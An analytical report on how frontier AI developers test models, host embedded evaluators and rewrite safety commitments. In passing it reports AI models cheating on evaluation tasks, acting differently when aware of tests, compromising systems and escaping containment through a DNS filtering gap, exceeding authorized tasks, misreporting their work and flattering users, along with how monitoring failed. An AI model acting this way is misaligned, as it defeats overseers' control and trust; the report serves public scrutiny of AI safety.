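Unreported testing windows could be longer or shorter than the reported ones. Testers who felt rushed have a reason to say so, which would make short windows more likely to become public, while developers that allowed plenty of time have a reason to advertise it. Reporting can be uneven even within a single card, as in the one for GPT-5.5, where OpenAI dated SecureBio's work but gave no length for Apollo's tests or for the capability tests by AISI, CAISI and the security company Irregular. Google is missing from the table because the compilation's only entry for it is Gemini 1.5 Pro, an early 2024 model that outside groups could use for "a number of weeks".

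### Days and hours of testing

Developers sometimes report the hours of testing instead of the dates. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 100 hours attacking the model's safeguards and another, 10a Labs, spent around 16. At eight hours a day, 100 hours would take one person two and a half working weeks but five people only two and a half days.

The number of hours testers worked measures their effort better than dates do, while dates show whether the results could have arrived in time to influence the launch. An outsider who has only one of the two can't tell a large team's intense three days from a single researcher's quick look.

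Astra's test supports part of OpenAI's argument about efficiency. In three days, Apollo ran one of its simulated tasks 30,000 times, which would be impossible without automation. Yet Apollo named the short window as one reason that the low rates of misbehavior it found were weak evidence about the model. Automation lets testers repeat a prepared task quickly, but it helps less when a surprising result means they need to design a new one.

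### OpenAI's promise of more time

A short test is a lapse only if the developer had promised a longer one, so the week of testing for GPT-4o probably wasn't a lapse. With Held's statement in July 2024, OpenAI publicly committed to allocating more time for this kind of testing, so a short test after that could be one.

The Financial Times report is the main evidence that OpenAI broke that commitment. Its eight sources included both OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), so the complaint was not only about outsiders. If staff again had less than a week to test a major model, OpenAI repeated the criticized conduct within nine months of promising to change it.

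The case has gaps, however. OpenAI never said how much more time it would allow, so even an increase from seven days to ten would have kept its promise. The eight people were anonymous, and accounts of the article don't specify how long OpenAI's own tests of o3 took. The table doesn't fill this gap because it covers only the testing times of METR, Apollo and other outside groups. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 show that OpenAI could give an outside group more time after the criticism, but not whether it did the same for its own staff.

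## What does a short test miss, and do embedded assessors solve the problem?

A short test tends to miss what testers have to discover for themselves, such as how capable a model is once someone has learned to use it well. A longer test helps with that, but it helps much less with dangers that arise while a developer is training a model or using it internally. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies to look for those dangers. This addresses a weakness of pre-release tests, but it doesn't guarantee anyone more time before a launch.

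### What testers do with the time

Much of a tester's time goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and a tester who stops at the first failure can't tell which. Rushed elicitation therefore makes a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR was concerned about how little time it had to test OpenAI's o3, and thought higher scores were possible "with more elicitation effort".

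Testers also need time to write new tasks, because models become too capable for the old ones to measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore judged whether the model could automate research mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff. Spending another month writing harder tests might have helped, but rerunning the existing ones would not have.

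Rare misbehavior takes many attempts to find. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a tester who tries 300 runs has about a 74% chance of missing it. With 3,000 runs, the chance falls to 5%. Someone also has to read the suspicious transcripts and decide whether the model deceived its users, made a mistake or ran into a flaw in the test.

When the developer supplies a new checkpoint, testers have to repeat some of this work and explain any results that changed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints and later the final launch candidates.

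### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo got access to Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before Anthropic released it and decided not to give a formal assessment. The model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take too long to develop.

A model's awareness of being tested weakens the evidence from any test of its behavior. As Apollo Research (2026) explained in May, a model that can both deceive people and recognize a test could behave well during the evaluation and differently once deployed. Apollo declined to run its existing tests and report the results. This was more informative than reporting a low rate of misbehavior, which would probably have reassured readers of the system card too much.

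Apollo lacked sufficient access as well as time. In May, it argued that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine both a model's answers and its internal workings. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* likewise concludes that Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

### Deep access and an unstable result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that better access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, a version without the usual safeguards, and answers to a questionnaire about the company's internal practices. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a software task would take a skilled person, in hours, when the model succeeds at it half the time. The model cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same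 setup, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. A few more days with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based that judgment on the long-term trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

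OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover only confidential information, and that the review had not changed any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

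### Dangers that arise before the launch test

Some testers argue that the debate over testing windows misses the main problem. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. By that argument, an outsider with 20 business days to test OpenAI's next product would have started too late.

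Apollo added that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model is running. A tester who can only send questions to a model and read the answers cannot check this. METR had made a similar argument in January 2025, well before the attack, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was seeking the role of embedded evaluator, which it got seven weeks later. The Hugging Face attack nevertheless supports the argument. But the argument applies to some dangers more than others. Whether a released model can help a novice make a biological weapon depends largely on that model and its safeguards, and more time with a near-final version would still help testers find out. So the attack is a good reason to add inside assessments, but not to accept three-day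 launch tests.

Assessors working inside a company can also run short of time. Charnock and colleagues describe two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

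### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He said they would verify that the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

Altman followed on September 12 by promising desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. OpenAI's official version ten days later was vaguer, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, but it didn't name a partner or set any terms.

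Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a six-member METR team this access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab), and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

| Assessor and host | What it examines | What it can publish | Main restriction |
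|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Its risk assessments, with no company veto | Anthropic can redact confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine people's control over them | Two reports | Claims based only on staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Its findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
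| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings as the work proceeds | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement is broader and has no announced end. The two OpenAI pilots with published lengths are much shorter. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee.

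Other researchers made the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This matters because a worried employee may know about a problem that no assessor has thought to look for.

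OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, the company's head of outside assessments, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what the public gains from embedded assessors. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked there from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began two months before Anthropic announced the employee-like access, so it isn't a full trial of the new terms. The work lasted nearly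 three times as long as the 20 days in the EU's guideline for a model evaluation.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could also read a private version, in which the company was less certain and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed" a doubling.

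METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. No launch test would have produced this finding, because it depended on private data about how Anthropic worked.

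However, readers could check very little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

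Whether a conclusion is good enough without its evidence depends on how settled the methods are. Apollo Research argues that an independent group can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without exposing secrets. Financial auditors do something similar, but they have agreed accounting rules. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR's report supports Cotra's objection, since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot check whether another expert would have interpreted it differently.

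The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete report, including what the public version leaves out. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Who can end the arrangements

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank examiners have a legal right to access, and a bank can't remove them after a bad report. METR, Apollo and the other assessors have access by agreement with the companies they assess. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this before Anthropic published its terms, but nothing announced since seems to give any assessor a right to stay.

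OpenAI's pilots can also lapse without anyone canceling them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six weeks with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. If Transluce wants more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and it will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. That gives OpenAI a reason to grant access.

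Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR accepts no payment for these assessments and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Money is more of a problem with Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator. Constantin reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic itself wrote that evaluations should be funded from pooled or government sources.

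### Repair or replacement?

Critics of short testing windows wanted outsiders to have weeks instead of days with a nearly finished model. The embedded arrangements don't appear to set any minimum for that. OpenAI could host Apollo for four months and still give it three days with the next model before launch, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. Embedding assessors therefore adds a different kind of scrutiny but doesn't by itself lengthen the testing window. Outsiders can tell whether companies have lengthened it only from the testing dates for future releases, which companies often don't report.

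Embedded work could still make short testing windows less harmful. An assessor who has spent months with a model's earlier checkpoints and the company's tools has already done much of the preparation that uses up the time in a launch test. This would help only if the same people did both the embedded work and the launch test, and if OpenAI let them use what they learned while embedded.

Companies can also break their new promises. Anthropic has given METR the access Amodei described, and METR has used it to publish a conclusion that made the company's August statement look too cautious. OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz thinks the terms plausibly satisfy a weaker pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Altman set no deadline, so it is too early to call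 the shortfall unremedied. The next chance to check will be Transluce's assessment, planned for early 2027.

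## When did companies change the promise instead of the conduct?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety frameworks so that they no longer prohibit some conduct that critics objected to or feared. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training or deploying models whose risks it could not keep acceptable. Both companies published and explained the new wording, but OpenAI broadened its 20% computing pledge without admitting any change.

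In a smaller case, Anthropic relaxed a deadline after missing it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, called for a round of evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. According to its version log (Anthropic, 2026), the company extended the interval to six months that October, arguing that rushed testing gave worse results. That argument may well have been right, and Anthropic disclosed the delay itself, but the change means that a five-month gap between evaluations would now comply with the policy.

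### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI published its new *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1 and the day before it released o3. The framework requires a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a tracked danger to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. If another developer releases a model at that threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

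Under the last condition, the minimum level of OpenAI's safeguards depends on the competitor's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on an invented scale and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards rated 4. OpenAI could lower its own to 5. If the competitor then dropped to 2, OpenAI could go down to 3 and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would limit these reductions, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

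Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not commit to acknowledging this step publicly.

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that its safeguards achieve less when a competitor's model lacks them. If people can already get help with a biological weapon elsewhere, refusing the same request prevents less harm. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all act on it, the least careful company sets the standard. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the clause's critics, according to Fortune (2025).

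OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune described this as a move from mandatory testing for disinformation risks to voluntary consideration. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The company reserved the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The boundary is coherent, but investigating misuse after a release can't replace a test that might have delayed it. OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework of 2026, though without risk tiers.

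OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research because it thought people outside classified programs could not fully study nuclear weapons development.

The change closest to an existing complaint concerned tests of fine-tuned models. On April 11 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI limited its biological tests of fine-tuned models to older models. Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety*, a summary of a Business Insider article, quotes a former employee who said that the new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and that OpenAI had left this off its list of changes. If that is right, OpenAI's framework still required these tests when the Financial Times published its report, and OpenAI removed the requirement four days later.

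The new rule has a technical case behind it, because users who can't fine-tune a model can't draw out its abilities that way. OpenAI still promised to test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and it gave fine-tuning as an example of what it would do if it released a model's weights. But someone who steals the weights can also fine-tune the model. The older rule covered that danger, while the newer one relies on security to prevent it.

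Much of the framework stayed binding. OpenAI still had to implement safeguards before deploying a High model, and to halt further development of a "Critical" one until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also promised to publish capability results and its reasons for each major deployment. But its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI promised outside evaluations only where they are "available and feasible" and it thinks a model warrants deeper testing.

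### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic changed a central commitment in its safety policy. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0 (2026), it set out the measures it thinks the whole industry needs and added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

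| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Restrict the model and, if necessary, pause training | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| A model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | Threshold removed |
| A model that dramatically speeds up AI progress | At least enough security to stop theft by states | That level of security recommended to the industry; Anthropic promises research toward it |
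| Competitors with weaker safeguards | May lower its own, if it acknowledges the risk and lobbies for regulation | Must explain any reliance on the comparison, with approval from its board and trust |
| Reporting on overall risk | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports at deployment | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some internal models |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay such a model if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

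The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote in version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor's conduct posed a serious risk to the world. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, this exception covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. By the second version, it applied if a competitor was on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding, and did not correct people who read it that way.

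### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. The second was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

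Anthropic also argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force a pause. That incentive can bias the measurements such rules rely on.

They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, particularly to the loss of the promise to pause, but became more positive after studying it closely. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred that it be honest about that rather than make a promise it would abandon under pressure. They still object, on practical grounds, that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also argue that it could have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals without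 needing any competitor to do the same, and that if it believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. The institute's reviewers called the leading companies' wider retreat from such pledges a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic did not reverse the change. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this did not commit it to pausing. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in July, still contains the sentence about not committing unilaterally.

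Anthropic must still maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish the Risk Reports, investigate employees' reports of violations, and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. Williams and Freund emphasize that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

The rewrite also did not change Anthropic's Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds. If Anthropic ever released a model while reporting that the risk was unacceptable, the release would be hard to reconcile with that promise, even if Anthropic argued that the Seoul text lets its approach evolve.

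### Google's tighter rules

Google moved in the other direction on April 17, 2026, when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend stronger security for models that reach its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. The new version, 3.1, was still the latest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google linked the increase to protection against "non-state actors and insider threats". Anthropic, by contrast, excluded sophisticated insiders from its own security standard in May 2025, the month it first put that standard into effect, arguing that they added little to the risks in question.

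Google also added "tracked" levels below its critical ones. Previously, the only formal threshold was for severe harm. A model that could help a modestly funded group cause significant but not severe harm with a biological weapon would now warrant proportionate safeguards. Google also combined misalignment, which it had treated as exploratory, with automated AI research in one category.

The revision only recommends the higher security level, and in July the Future of Life Institute was still asking Google to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". The new glossary counts different versions as the same model when their basic abilities come from the same original training run. This definition may help Google in an earlier dispute with the Midas Project, because it supports Google's reply that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro also covered the improved Deep Think mode.

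### Telling a correction from an escape

Three questions help separate an honest correction from an attempt to escape a commitment. Did the company announce the change before the old rule applied to a model it wanted to train or release? Did it explain the change? Did it replace what it removed with an equally strong safeguard? Timing matters because a company has a motive to find a rule mistaken when the rule is about to restrict it. One can judge whether the new safeguard is as strong by comparing what the old and new texts would require for the same model on the same day.

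| Change | Before the rule applied? | Explained? | Equal safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: competitor clause | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI: persuasion | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI: fine-tuned models | No | Apparently not | Partly |
| Anthropic: promise to pause | Yes, but narrowly | Yes | No |
| Google: higher security | Yes | Yes | Stronger |

OpenAI openly weakened its promise by adding the competitor clause, but it was not avoiding a safeguard it already had to apply, because by its own account none of its models could yet pose severe risks. The change on fine-tuned models looks most like an attempt to avoid an existing safeguard, because it came four days after public criticism and OpenAI apparently didn't mention it. However, this judgment relies on a former employee's account of the change.

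Google deserves credit for tightening its security rule before it had to apply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, its flagship two months earlier, had reached none of the critical levels. The new definition of a model deserves less credit because it came after the dispute over Deep Think.

Anthropic's timing is the hardest to judge. The company said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. But on February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, while admitting that crossing it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and the written safety case it required. In Anthropic's favor, the company had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover much of the same material, and had explained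 its reasons for the change at length.

The new safeguards are still weaker than the old promise. The public learns more from Risk Reports, especially about models that Anthropic uses only internally, but a report can't stop Anthropic from training a model. The difference may already matter. Anthropic's remaining threshold for automated research is reached when AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, and METR estimated this fall that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's comparison isn't identical to Anthropic's threshold, but if Anthropic decided that it had reached the threshold, the 2025 policy would have required security against theft by states, unless the company invoked its footnote. The 2026 policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic has significantly redacted its report.

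## Which criticized lapses were fixed?

Some companies did change what they were criticized for. Google and xAI began publishing model cards on launch day, and Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3. OpenAI dropped exit agreements that threatened departing employees' equity, and it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. It made both changes within a week, and they seem to have held. OpenAI has found it much harder to contain its own models during training. The safeguards it announced in August 2026 failed about a month later, and their replacements are too new to judge.

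| Case | Main critics | Time to fix | Main cost to OpenAI | Next occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Former staff and Vox | 6 days | Its hold over former staff | Former staff criticize it openly |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users | 3 days to begin the withdrawal | An update that had tested well | GPT-5 was less flattering in OpenAI's tests |
| Containment, July 2026 | State officials, senators and researchers | Weeks, then a second attempt | Two pauses and slower research | First fix failed; second not yet tested for long |

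### The exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

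Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that the company was already revising its paperwork. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

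OpenAI had never publicly promised to let former staff criticize it, so this was a lapse only if the agreements were illegal. In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements were illegal because they discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected such reports.

The change cost OpenAI almost no money, since by its own account it had never used the clause, but the company could no longer count on former employees to stay silent. Within two weeks, Kokotajlo and others published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. Steven Adler and Miles Brundage, who left later, have also criticized OpenAI publicly, with no known threat to their equity.

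In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

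The 2024 fix appears to have held, since the researchers criticized OpenAI openly after their dismissal and ABC News reported no complaint from them about equity. But the fix protects only people who have left. Current staff could still lose their jobs, and the researchers said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

Outsiders can check this fix better than most other fixes because hundreds of people received OpenAI's letters or have since seen its exit papers. The company couldn't easily keep all of them quiet if the old clause returned.

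### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it, and one posted a reply in which it applauded the user's decision to stop taking medication. The update fell short of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, which already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman acknowledged the problem on April 27, and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

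In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The company gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

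OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try models before launch, and announce even small updates.

OpenAI gave up one update immediately, but in the long run it may also have to hold back models that users prefer, because people often like being flattered. When it launched GPT-5 that August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. The protest showed that a warmer model could be worth money, though not all of those users missed the flattery.

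GPT-5 was the next comparable launch. OpenAI reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them. That meets the definition of a fix, though only by OpenAI's own measurements. In a joint exercise that summer, Anthropic tested its own models and several earlier OpenAI models, and found some sycophancy in all of them except o3. It did not test GPT-5.

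Users could see that OpenAI had withdrawn the update, and anyone can test a released model for flattery. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI now stops a launch when a tester is uneasy about the model, because it makes that decision before the public has access.

### Pauses in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face began during an internal OpenAI test of the models' hacking skills. According to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities, and they also compromised parts of its research systems. The US Senate and California's attorney general each opened an investigation.

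In response, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI described the "great cost and delays" of the new security work, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the extra monitoring.

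OpenAI aimed for its new monitoring to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, the company expected them to pause the run. Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

On September 20 a research model escaped again. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the model was trying to answer a research question when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used that gap to contact an outside chatbot. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

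OpenAI met its August target for the alert but paused the run about two hours later than its limit allowed. The harm was far smaller than at Hugging Face. But the same kind of failure recurred after intense public criticism, so the August measures don't count as a fix. They did help OpenAI find the problem on its own, which California alleges it failed to do in July.

The second, broader pause covered training, evaluations and any tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, and lasted 11 days, until October 1. TechSpot reported that OpenAI also abandoned its training of the escaped model and planned a new run.

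### Offline training and the shelved model

On October 23, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have live internet access during training. They use a stored copy of the web instead, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). This presumably has a drawback for OpenAI, which sells agents that work on the live web, since a stored copy can't reproduce everything those agents will encounter there.

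OpenAI has also changed how it stops a model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), describes a central system called Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The computers that run the models enforce the order, so it works even if a research project hasn't built its own off switch. A fault in Control Room also stops the output of frontier research models. These features directly address the September failure, because the model's contact with the internet should now pause the run automatically.

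OpenAI doesn't promise that the barriers will hold, and it uses its strongest models to attack them. The headings in *Securing our frontier model training environment* list what the attacks found: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding these weaknesses in a deliberate test is much better than finding them in an accident, but the design still had them after the company had strengthened it once.

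During the September pause, OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized task and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

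This decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to let deception block a launch. OpenAI's *Safety*, a page listing its announcements, shows that it published a card for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26 and had released GPT-6.1 Sol by early November. GPT-6.2 Astra followed that month, so OpenAI went without a new flagship for only weeks. Whether the safety standard held depends on how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with the canceled model on the same two tests.

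### Did criticism cause the 2026 changes?

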